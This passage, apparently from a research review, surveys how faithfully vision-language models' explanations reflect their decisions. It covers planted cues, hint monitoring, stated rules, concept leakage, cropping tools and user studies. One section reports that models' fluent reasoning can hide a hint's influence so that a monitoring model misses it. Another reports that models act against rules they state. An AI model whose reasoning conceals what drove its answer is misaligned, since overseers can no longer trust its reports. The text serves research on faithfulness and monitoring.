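An irrelevant cue can also sway a model, and its chain of thought may or may not mention this. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested this with 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option. Others were in the image, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object.

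If a model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, the cue had probably swayed it. Another language model then classified whether the reasoning gave the cue as a reason, mentioned it but dismissed it, or left it out. Models without reinforcement learning almost never gave the cue as a reason, even if they had been trained on written examples of reasoning. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning did so much more often, but less often for cues in the image than for cues in the text. Hardly any reasoning mentioned a box's thickness or whether an object was on the left or the right.

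Some chains of thought showed a cue's influence without mentioning it. In one, the model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning sign. But they were rarer with cues in the image, which the model was also least likely to mention in its reasoning.

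Balasubramanian and colleagues also examined shortcuts that models had learned in training. When models classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, they often cited the background in their reasoning. In a dataset of celebrities, blond hair is more common among the women. When models classified the celebrities' hair as blond or not, many mentioned the person's gender, but none gave it as a reason. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to acknowledge a cue that seems reasonable to use. A person might cite a lake as a reason to call a bird a waterbird, but would hardly cite gender as evidence of hair colour, and a model that learned to explain itself from human writing could do the same.

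The evidence about gender is weaker than the evidence about planted cues. The hair itself may have caused the errors, as with the classifier that often failed to recognise blond men as blond. If so, an explanation that left out gender would be accurate. Planted cues avoid this problem because the two versions of a question differ only in the cue.

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether someone reading the reasoning could detect such an influence. They used mathematics problems in which the whole problem, including the question, was part of the image. To the text prompt they added a hint towards a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor had indicated option B. They measured the hint's effect as

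effect = P(hinted answer, with the hint) − P(hinted answer, without the hint)

If a model chooses B in one run out of ten without the hint and in six out of ten with it, the hint's effect is 50 percentage points. About one in six of the B answers given with the hint would have occurred anyway, so a reader can't be expected to find the hint's influence in all of them. Nearly every type of hint had an effect on the four VLMs tested, even though the models usually solved these problems without one.

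Another VLM then monitored the reasoning in two tasks. In the first, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the second, it was not told about hints and judged whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The second task is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which cue to look for.

Models trained only to follow instructions seldom mentioned the hint, but their short reasoning often contradicted the image, which helped the monitor that had no information about hints. Models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often, so a monitor checking for it could usually find it. But their long, fluent reasoning could include the hint in what looked like an analysis of the diagram, and the monitor without information about hints often classified this as real visual reasoning. A newer monitor, GPT-5.4-mini,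 did about as well as the first on the cases the researchers tried, so the first monitor's limited ability was probably not the main problem.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tested how early a model's answer was determined. They cut the reasoning off after each step and measured the probability of each option. In 18 VLMs, the final answer was often the most probable option before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, so much of the later text may have supported a choice that was already likely. But for models trained to reason, accuracy on the mathematics problems kept rising as the researchers included more of the reasoning, which shows that the later steps contributed to the answer.

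### Following a stated rule

A VLM can also state a general rule for its decisions. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested only whether a model follows the rule it states. They used colour names because there is no correct answer to how much of a drawing must be red before it counts as red, so the model can choose any rule.

The researchers took black-and-white outline drawings and coloured between 0% and 100% of each object. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red apple, and others an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. They also used plain shapes, which have no usual colour. They asked five VLMs what colour the object in each picture was, and what minimum share of an object's pixels must be a given colour for the object to be called that colour. A model that gives a threshold of 50% should call an apple "white" if 40% of it is red, and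 "red" if 60% is.

GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with familiar colours. This figure is probably not an average over all the drawings, since compliance of about 40% is a low point in the detailed results. When more than 55% of an object was coloured, the models almost always named the colour, as most of their rules required. The violations were concentrated in drawings with less colour. For one drawing of an apple, GPT-5-mini stated a threshold of 50%, described the pixels as predominantly white and still answered "red".

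Language priors seem to play a large part. When an object had no colour, four of the five models still named its usual colour in 15% to 25% of cases. They never did this with plain shapes. The models also followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for shapes. With the amount of visible colour matched, the difference was 29 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that priors affected least. But the models also broke their rules more often for objects drawn in unusual colours, and an expectation that strawberries are red can't explain calling a mostly white strawberry "blue". Nemitz and colleagues think that recognising an object interferes with following the rule even when its colour is unusual, but how this would work is unclear.

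A model might also break its rule because it misjudges how much of the object is coloured. The researchers tested this by asking the models to estimate it. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the true figures, so poor estimates don't explain their violations. The other three models tended to overestimate, which may explain some of their violations.

The rules were also unstable. When a model was shown the picture while stating its threshold, the threshold rose with the amount of colour. For Qwen3.5-9B, it went from about 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones. The model seems to have made up a rule for each picture instead of reporting one it applied throughout.

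### Did people follow their rules?

Nemitz and colleagues gave a similar task to 173 people and concluded that they were faithful to their rules. The raw figures suggest otherwise:

| When people stated their rule | Average stated threshold | Threshold observed in their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before judging the drawings | 60% | 33% |
| After judging the drawings | 52% | 26% |

People typically began to name the colour at about half the coverage they had said was needed. For drawings near 50% coverage, their answers matched their stated rules only about 30% of the time, no better than GPT-5-mini's worst results.

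The researchers attribute this to misperception. In earlier studies, people overestimated how much of a scene a colour covered, so someone who sees a drawing that is one-third red may believe it is more than half red. On this account, people apply their rule correctly to a wrong estimate. This is reasonable, but the overestimates that Nemitz and colleagues cite, 10% to 20%, are not quite large enough. Even if these are percentage points, 33% coverage would look like 43% to 53%, which is still short of the stated 60%. The researchers also asked the VLMs to estimate coverage, but did not ask the people they surveyed.

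They also point out that people's answers were over 80% consistent with the thresholds observed in their behaviour. But the researchers derived those thresholds from the same answers, so anyone who switches from "white" to the colour at a fairly steady point will score well, whatever rule they stated. The figure therefore shows that people were consistent, but not whether they followed their stated rules.

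A better argument is that people who stated their rule first had higher thresholds, both stated and observed. Their observed threshold was seven percentage points higher, which suggests that stating a rule had some influence on their later judgements but doesn't show that they applied the number they gave.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that the mismatch between people's rules and their answers, whatever its cause, did not depend on whether the object was familiar, although it did for the VLMs. People judged apples, blue strawberries and plain shapes in much the same way, and they never named a colour for an uncoloured object.

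## Can the text be made part of the decision itself?

A model can generate its answer and its reason in one string without the answer depending on the reason. Developers can instead build a system whose answering step receives only what the explanation contains. A reader then knows what information the answering step received, though the parts of the system that produced that information may still be opaque.

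### Answering from a description

*Tell-and-Answer* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the image with a description before answering a question about it. One network estimates the probability that each of 256 common words, such as "phone" or "sit", applies to the image, and a captioning model writes a sentence about the image. An answering network then picks one of 3,000 answers using only the word probabilities, the caption and the question.

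The researchers changed the caption in a version of the system without the word probabilities. Given the caption "a group of people playing frisbee in a field", the system correctly named the sport as frisbee. When they replaced "frisbee" with "soccer", the answer became "soccer". With an empty caption, the answer became "tennis", the most common answer to that question.

The description also helps to locate the source of a mistake. In one case, the system answered "beer" when the glass held water, and the caption had mentioned a man and a plate of food but left out the glass that the question was about. In another, the answering network was at fault. It answered that a car was walking next to the bus, even though the caption correctly mentioned a cow walking in the street.

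The full system answered 59.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 60.8% and 61.8% for two of the best single models and 66.7% for an ensemble trained on extra data. Replacing the image therefore reduced accuracy only slightly by the standards of 2018. The system could still rely on language priors, because the answering network receives the question. The caption-only version scored 46.2% with empty captions, compared with 54.9% with generated ones.

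Li and colleagues estimate that nearly 30% of the correct answers were guesses. They counted an answer as a guess if the description had few words in common with the question. This is a rough measure, since a description that mentions a frisbee would answer "What is the round toy?" without sharing any of its words.

### What a score can carry besides its name

A less obvious problem is that small differences between the word probabilities can carry information that isn't in the meanings of the words. A user might read a list of the ten most likely words, while the answering network receives all 256 probabilities.

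Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which score concepts with human names, such as "yellow belly", and then predict a label from the scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which the only concepts were "3" and "4". With yes-or-no values, a model could recognise the 3s and 4s but would have to guess among the other eight digits, so it would be right about 30% of the time. Given the exact scores instead, a model can do much better than its concepts should allow. A 9 looks a little like a 4 and might score 0.2 for "4", while a 0 might score 0.01, so the score for "4" also helps to identify 9s.

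*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the yes-or-no values, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty about the label. Suppose half the crested birds in a collection are cardinals and half are waxwings. Knowing that a bird has a crest then leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the crest score is always 0.9 for cardinals and 0.7 for waxwings, the score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. The explanation "because it has a crest" would be the same for both birds, although the model used the exact score to tell them apart.

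Accurate concepts don't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model's label depends on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more their concept scores reveal about the label than the true concept values do. Three of them scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but that is because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

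Rounding every score to yes or no closes this channel. It also discards useful information about uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes".

### Asking questions until the label is clear

Information pursuit classifies an image by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 200 bird species with 312 questions about features such as beak shape and belly colour. A neural network answers the questions from the photograph. A second model, which has learned how the answers vary between species, chooses each question and updates the probability of every species.

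The method always picks the question expected to reveal the most about the species, given the answers so far:

next question = the q that maximises I(answer to q; species | earlier answers)

It then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

p(species | all answers) ∝ p(new answer | species, earlier answers) × p(species | earlier answers)

Suppose there are four equally likely species and three possible questions. Cardinals and scarlet tanagers are mostly red, cardinals and blue jays have crests, and tanagers and goldfinches have black wings. The network is right 90% of the time about red, 80% about crests and 75% about black wings, and its errors are independent. The questions would initially provide 0.53, 0.28 and 0.19 bits of information, so the method asks about red first, and then about the crest. If the answers are "yes", "yes" and "no", the probabilities change as follows:

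| Species | At the start | Mostly red: yes | Crest: yes | Black wings: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 25% | 45% | 72% | 83% |
| Scarlet tanager | 25% | 45% | 18% | 7% |
| Blue jay | 25% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Goldfinch | 25% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

If the method stops at 80% confidence, it outputs "cardinal", and the three answers are the explanation.

For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, the real system had four candidates left after five questions, including whether the bird had a yellow belly and a yellow throat. A question about a black breast eliminated two of them, and one about the colour of the back eliminated the tropical kingbird. The system was 99% confident after nine questions, fewer than the 14.7 it asked on average.

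It classified 76.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.7% for the best unrestricted network the researchers cite. The gap came from describing each bird only by a neural network's judgments of these attributes. Asking so few questions did not cause it, since using all 312 answers gave 76.8%, and an ordinary neural network trained on the same answers got 76.3%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that such explanations are guaranteed to be faithful. This is correct for the step from the answers to the species, but not for the step from the photograph to the answers. The network that answers "yellow belly" might respond to yellow leaves, or it might recognise the species by other means and give that species' usual features. Its training encourages the second, because the attribute labels were noisy and the researchers replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than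 half the photographs of a species showed black wings, every photograph of that species got the label "black wings". Like the 2016 captioning system, a network trained this way could add typical features that the photograph doesn't show.

Later versions made the method easier to apply. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, trained a network to choose the next question directly, without a full model of how the answers vary. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) used a language model to write the questions and a vision-language model to answer them, which removes the need for human attribute labels. The paper names more precise VQA systems as a goal for future work. Better answers would help, but there would still be no explanation of how the vision-language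 model reached them.

### Running a program

A program can also serve as the explanation. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses a language model to turn a question about an image into Python code that calls existing vision models, and then runs the code. For the question "Are there more cardinals than sparrows?", the program might call a detector once for each species, count the results and compare the totals. The system needed no further training and matched or beat the best results of the time on several complex tasks, so this design doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

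The program is an exact record of the steps that led to the answer. A reader can check that it compares the right numbers and can inspect the regions the detector returned. But the code doesn't show why the detector counted a red leaf as a cardinal, or why the language model wrote this program rather than another. How much a program explains also depends on how finely it divides the task. A program that passes the whole question to a VQA model in a single call is still an accurate record, but it explains almost nothing.

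### Answering only from the displayed region

The evidence for answering a question about a document is often a few words on a page, so a system can display the region it reads. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built a system called CoExVQA that does this. It first produces a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to the question. It uses the heatmap to adjust the page's visual features, then predicts a box around the answer from the adjusted features. Finally, it crops the page to that box, enlarges the crop, and generates the answer from the crop and the question alone.

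The table compares CoExVQA with Pix2Struct, a model that reads the whole page, and DocVXQA, an earlier system that learns a mask over the page. The scores are ANLS, which measures how closely an answer's spelling matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | DocVQA dataset | PFL-DocVQA dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| DocVXQA | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| CoExVQA | 0.43 | 0.78 |

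The restriction lowered scores, especially on DocVQA, the smaller dataset. Most of the drop seems to come from choosing the wrong region. When the researchers cropped DocVQA pages to the true answer box, the score was 0.87, higher than Pix2Struct's. On average, the predicted box covered 70% of the answer's area when CoExVQA was right and 13% when it was wrong. The comparison with Pix2Struct is also uneven, because Pix2Struct divided the page into eight times as many patches.

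The box is a stronger restriction than the heatmap, because nothing outside the box reaches the final step. When Indrehus and colleagues blanked the part of the heatmap that matched an independent estimate of relevance, the DocVQA score fell from 0.43 to 0.37. When they also removed the visual features at those positions, it fell to 0.25. The heatmap therefore influences the answer, but much of the information can bypass it. Neither the heatmap nor the box shows why the system chose that region, and that choice can depend on anything on the page.

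Seventeen people evaluated 204 examples. They recognised 88% of the correct answers as correct and 91% of the wrong ones as wrong. In another task, they answered the question using only CoExVQA's visual explanation. They found the correct answer in 88% of the cases that CoExVQA had answered correctly, but in only 15% of those it had got wrong. The displayed region thus usually contained the answer when CoExVQA was right, and a region without the answer could warn a reader of an error. These rates alone don't show how much the explanations helped, since people can often check such an answer by reading the page. Participants also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong (5.76 on a seven-point scale), but they may not do so in practice.

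### Looking again while reasoning

Many recent VLMs can crop and enlarge parts of an image as they reason, an approach known as "thinking with images". The model writes some text, requests a crop, receives it as a new image, and continues. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) also lists tools that read printed text in an image or draw on it. Unlike CoExVQA, these models keep the whole image and all their earlier text, so the answer doesn't have to depend on any crop, even though the sequence of crops looks like a record of the evidence.

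*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V*, a set of questions about small objects in large images. Another VLM checked whether the models' crops showed the object each question asked about. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The models got the rest right without ever zooming in on the object.

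A crop of the right object may still have no effect on the answer. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the crops with wrong regions of the image and left the reasoning text unchanged. Accuracy on V* fell by 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither drop was statistically significant. When they put mistakes into the text and left the crops unchanged, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points. This is good evidence that the answers depended more on the text than on the crops. The first test may understate the role of the crops, though, because the unchanged text could describe what the original crop had shown.

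In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by replacing the first crop before the model wrote anything about it. The new crop either showed the object or came from elsewhere in the image. They then checked whether the model's next piece of text described the object as visible. They tested the two earlier models as well as CodeV, which Hou and colleagues had trained to crop the right regions, and their own model, FaithTwI.

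| Model | Described an absent object as visible | Described a visible object as absent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes's text was almost the same whatever the crop showed. CodeV described objects as absent from crops that showed them. The unfamiliarity of the substituted crops doesn't fully explain this, since CodeV made the same mistake on 84.1% of its own crops that showed the object. Access to the cropping tool raised the accuracy of DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV by at most 3 points on the three benchmarks tested, and sometimes lowered it.

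Requesting a crop may help even if the model never receives it. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) trained models to write the request without getting an image back, and the models kept much of the improvement attributed to the tool. Writing down what to look for, and where, may itself improve the answer. However, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models on five benchmarks and found that most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of well-planned runs in which the model used what the crops showed.

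### Rewarding steps that show the evidence

These models learn to crop through reinforcement learning, which often rewards correct answers and sometimes the mere use of a tool. Neither reward requires a useful crop. Hou and colleagues therefore trained CodeV with a reward for each crop as well:

reward = λ₁ × (correctness of the answer) + λ₂ × (average usefulness of the crops)

A separate VLM judges usefulness from the question and the crop alone, so persuasive reasoning can't raise the score. Trained with this reward, CodeV produced relevant crops about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other models that regularly used tools. But Zhao and colleagues' results show that it often described those crops incorrectly.

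Other researchers reward accurate boxes. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) rewards a model both for answering correctly and for drawing boxes that overlap with those marking the true evidence. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), a similar reward modestly raised average accuracy when the model marked objects with boxes, but brought no clear gains when it marked them with points. These rewards have the same weakness as CodeV's, since a model can draw the right box and base its answer on something else.

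Liu and colleagues reward crops that are sufficient and small. Another VLM tries to answer the question from the crops alone. If it succeeds, the model receives a bonus proportional to

average crop size across attempts ÷ crop size in this attempt

A crop half the average size therefore receives twice the average bonus. Without the size term, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the whole image, which is sufficient but explains nothing. With both terms, the crops on V* were sufficient for 76% of questions, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing these crops with wrong regions now lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.7 points. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points, so the answers still depended far more on the text than on the crops.

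Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions, because a model that can answer them without zooming is rewarded even when it ignores the crop. They selected questions that the current model answered better when given the correct crop, and repeated the selection as the model improved. They also rewarded the model for answering without the tool when it could do so reliably. On HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images, the resulting model, FaithTwI, scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it. This difference is better evidence that its answers benefit from the crops.

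Their own comparisons suggest that FaithTwI learned to describe crops accurately largely by imitating accurate descriptions, and that the selection mattered less. An initial training stage used 1,000 worked examples, in which the text after each crop describes what the crop shows and states whether the object is there. In the substituted-crop test, FaithTwI was right about whether the object was visible 94.5% of the time. Without the selection and the reward for tool-free answers, this fell only to 91.9%. Without the initial training stage, it fell to 51.9%, and the model described absent objects as visible 96.3% of the time.

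## Do explanations give non-experts a correct picture of what a model can do?

People who use a vision model form a mental model of what it can do and when it will fail. Good explanations should make this mental model more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from studies of VQA systems, where people learned a lot from seeing how a system behaved and explanations sometimes helped them further. But in an experiment that isolated the effect of written explanations, the explanations led people to overestimate a defective system.

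### Learning a model's habits

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had 280 crowd workers predict the behaviour of a VQA model. Each worker received one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers learned what the model had done after each prediction. The last 50 were a test without feedback.

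| Prediction | Always making the same guess | Workers without feedback | Workers with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 58.3% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| The exact answer | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.1% |

(The same guess means always predicting success in the first row, and always giving the model's most common answer to that question in the second.)

Fifty examples were enough to teach people some of the model's tendencies. They learned that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired questions with random images, so the umbrella question often came with a picture without an umbrella. Workers had to rely on their knowledge of the model in such cases, because knowing the right answer didn't help.

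The study tested three types of explanation, none of which was a sentence. One was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were attention maps over the image and the question, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback.

The confidence bars could hardly have helped, because a network trained on the same five numbers predicted the model's failures with 61.4% accuracy, little better than always predicting success. The Grad-CAM heatmaps seem to contain more information, since a network that received them along with the question reached 73.1%. That network had far more training examples than any worker, so people may not have had enough time to learn what the heatmaps meant. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns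 in the explanations.

### Predicting failures with explanations

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) got a more favourable result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. They split 90 people into groups of 15 and had them predict whether a VQA system would answer correctly. Each person completed as many trials as they could in an hour. After every prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the system's five most likely answers, so even the control group received feedback.

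| Explanation | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 4,124 |
| Attention map | 1,826 |
| Attention map that users could redraw to see how the answer changed | 1,021 |
| Attention map that highlights whole objects | 1,435 |
| Boxes around objects, a diagram of their relationships, and text | 1,261 |
| All of these | 846 |

The groups with explanations predicted the system's behavior more accurately than the control group. The improvement was statistically significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). This suggests that explanations didn't just make people more suspicious of the system in general, since that should have made them worse at predicting its successes as well as better at predicting its failures.

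The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which assumes independent trials, but each person contributed dozens. People in the control group also completed about 275 trials each, compared with 56 for those who saw every type of explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on each question.

The study can't show whether the text helped, because participants saw it only alongside other explanations. People, not the VQA system, wrote the text as descriptions of parts of the image, and a program selected the descriptions of the regions with the most attention. The text therefore described the picture correctly whether or not the system had recognised anything in it.

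Participants rated how helpful each explanation was before predicting whether the system would answer correctly. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong, probably because a convincing explanation led people to expect a correct answer either way. People who could redraw the attention map were more confident than the other explanation groups but less accurate on average. Seeing every type of explanation brought no extra benefit, and some participants said in interviews that there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted.

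In a second study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could tell which kinds of question a model handles best. The study had forty participants in four groups of ten. Two groups used an older VQA model and two used a newer one, and one group for each model also saw the model's attention maps. In every block of trials, the model answered one question each about an action, an attribute such as colour, an object and a count. Participants saw the answers and then ranked the four question types by how well the model had done.

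With the maps, people's rankings correlated more strongly with the model's real accuracy. The correlation rose from 0.757 to 0.805 for the older model, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and from 0.611 to 0.921 for the newer one, which was significant. The study doesn't give separate results for right and wrong answers. Both models were best at actions and worst at counting, so anyone who already expected counting to be hard had an advantage in ranking. With only ten people per group, a few such participants could have noticeably changed the results.

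### Explaining what the system could not see

These two studies didn't isolate the effect of sentences, and the researchers didn't know exactly which abilities the systems lacked. The greyscale experiment by Sieker and colleagues addressed both problems. A system given a greyscale image can't detect colours, so an accurate mental model of it would include that limitation.

The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers with normal colour vision. They all saw images in full colour, each with a question and a system's answer. Half the participants also saw the system's explanation. The 128 items came from three systems, NLX-GPT, PJ-X and Uni-NLX, and used photographs from VQA-X and computer-generated scenes from CLEVR-X. Participants didn't know that, for half the items, the system had received the image in greyscale. They rated, from 1 to 5, whether the system recognised colours, shapes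 and materials, whether it understood the scene, and whether it was competent overall.

NLX-GPT's answers to "What season is it?" show why the defect was hard to spot. It answered "summer" for the colour photograph. For the greyscale version, it answered "fall" but still mentioned green trees, which it could do from a language prior. A participant looking at the colour photograph would have no reason to suspect that the system had received no colour. In the computer-generated scenes, 59 of the 64 questions mentioned colour, so the question often supplied the colour words.

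Every rating rose when explanations were added, including the rating for colour recognition, which should have fallen or stayed the same if the explanations had exposed the defect. The table gives the average ratings for greyscale items without and with explanations.

| System and images | Colours | Shapes | Materials | Scene | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 1.73 → 2.36 | 2.23 → 2.70 | 1.71 → 2.32 | 1.87 → 2.29 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
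| PJ-X, photographs | 1.71 → 2.25 | 2.08 → 2.53 | 1.74 → 2.32 | 1.83 → 2.23 | 1.60 → 1.88 |
| NLX-GPT, generated scenes | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.08 → 2.95 | 1.94 → 2.62 | 1.97 → 2.61 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, generated scenes | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.89 | 2.11 → 2.82 | 2.16 → 2.61 | 1.91 → 2.21 |

Some of these increases may be justified. Shapes remain visible in greyscale, and an explanation that correctly mentions a cylinder is evidence that the system can recognise one. The higher ratings for colour can't be justified this way. For NLX-GPT on photographs, the rating for colour recognition rose more than the rating for any other ability. On the generated scenes, it rose less than the ratings for shapes, materials and scene understanding, so the explanations there may have helped people a little to identify colour as the weak point.

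Every greyscale answer was wrong, and participants recognised this in 88% of cases without explanations and 90% with them, so the explanations didn't persuade people that the answers were right. Participants who saw explanations also noticed that these didn't match the pictures, rating their consistency with the image at only 1.5 to 2.0 out of 5 on average. Yet they rated the systems' abilities higher than the group without explanations did. Perhaps a fluent sentence with some correct details makes a wrong answer seem nearly right.

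Sieker and colleagues' conclusion that explanations generally raise a system's perceived competence, regardless of how it actually performs, is too broad. All the average ratings for greyscale items stayed below the middle of the scale, so the explanations made the systems seem less incompetent rather than competent. When the systems received colour images and answered correctly, the explanations made no significant difference to the ratings of individual abilities. Averaged over the four rows, the rating for overall competence fell from 4.48 to 4.29, mainly because people rated PJ-X lower once they had read its explanations.

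The experiment also exposed a weakness of BERTScore. When NLX-GPT was given photographs in greyscale instead of colour, people's rating of how well its explanations fitted the image fell from 4.53 to 1.85, but BERTScore stayed at 0.72. BERTScore changed by at most 0.02 for any system. A developer relying on it would not have noticed that the system no longer had colour information.

### How far the greyscale result goes

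The three systems were small, specialised models trained to imitate human explanations. A current VLM might respond that the photograph is black and white, which would immediately reveal the problem to the user. Or it might answer "green" from a language prior, as VLMs did when they named the usual colour of objects in uncoloured drawings. The 2024 results don't show which response is more common.

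Sieker and colleagues kept only items that a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. This made it likely that the missing colour had caused the error, but it meant that participants never saw a correct answer based on a greyscale image, so they could have given low ratings just because the answers were wrong. Even without explanations, people rated colour recognition lower than the other specific abilities in most cases, so the wrong answers alone gave some clue to the defect.

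A more serious limit is that participants rated each item separately and saw a mixture of systems, datasets and colour conditions. The mixture was meant to keep participants from getting used to one setting, but it also kept them from learning how any one system behaved. The ratings therefore measure people's impressions of a single answer and its explanation, which may differ from the mental model someone forms after using a system for a week. A follow-up could give each person only one system, with greyscale input throughout, and then ask them to predict which new questions it would get wrong.

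More exposure to a system might not be enough for users to understand what it can do. If it always describes trees as green and the user only sees green trees, its explanations will keep looking accurate. The user would learn more from a run of wrong answers about the colours of cars or shirts, which are harder to guess from language priors.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of explanation alone doesn't account for the conflicting results, because attention maps helped in both 2020 studies but not in 2018. They also didn't help in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), where people's predictions of whether a VQA model would be correct were 57.2% accurate without the maps and 56.9% with them.

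One reason, according to this last paper, is that people expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the maps did so almost equally for right and wrong answers. Their average correlation with the regions that people look at was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. In one example, the map correctly highlighted a dump truck, but the model answered "pickup". A textual explanation that mentions the right object can mislead people in the same way.

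Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict the VQA model's failures and highlighted the image regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. Combined with attention maps, these error maps improved people's predictions. The error maps are more like a warning from a second model than an explanation of how the VQA model reached its answer. Some textual explanations also help for reasons other than describing how a model reached its answer. In the activity study by Park and colleagues, explanations improved people's guesses partly because they could reveal the system's hidden output.

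Feedback seems to matter more than the type of explanation, but it doesn't explain the disagreement between studies either, since participants received it in the 2018 study and both 2020 studies. The variety of questions may partly explain the disagreement. In 2018, each worker saw the same question 100 times and could learn the model's usual response, which left little for an explanation to add. Workers without feedback had no chance to learn what the explanations meant. In the first 2020 study, the questions kept changing, so people couldn't rely on knowing the model's usual response to one question, and feedback let them learn which explanations accompanied errors. This account fits the results, but no experiment has tested it by varying feedback and question variety together.

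Another option is to show people well-chosen examples of the model's behaviour. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) showed people a VQA model's answer to a question about one image, then its answers to the same question about two other images. For example, the model correctly answered "tennis" for one photograph and "baseball" for a real photograph of a baseball game, which suggests that it can recognise sports. But it also answered "baseball" when the researchers removed the racket from the tennis photograph. Such examples helped people predict the model's behaviour more than random examples did. Real photographs with different answers worked best, though edited images could also work. Like answers to related questions, these examples show the model's behaviour directly, but people may still draw the wrong general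 lesson from them.

The studies also differed in whether they measured the accuracy of participants' predictions or their impressions of a system, such as a rating of 2.36 for colour recognition. An explanation could raise such ratings without changing anyone's predictions. For instance, the greyscale participants judged the systems more favourably but were no worse at recognising wrong answers.

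A similar effect appears with explanations that contain no sentences. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, describe earlier experiments that explained a handwritten-digit classifier's decisions by showing people similar training images. People who saw these images judged the classifier's mistakes to be less wrong, though they still recognised them as mistakes. Ford and Keane then tested 96 people with both familiar digits and numerals from the Indian language Kannada, which they could not read. With the unfamiliar numerals, participants had more trouble telling right classifications from wrong ones. People can learn from a model's mistakes only if they notice them, and a patient looking at a scan cannot see that an answer is wrong in the way a VQA user can when the model names the wrong season.

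### Evidence on current models

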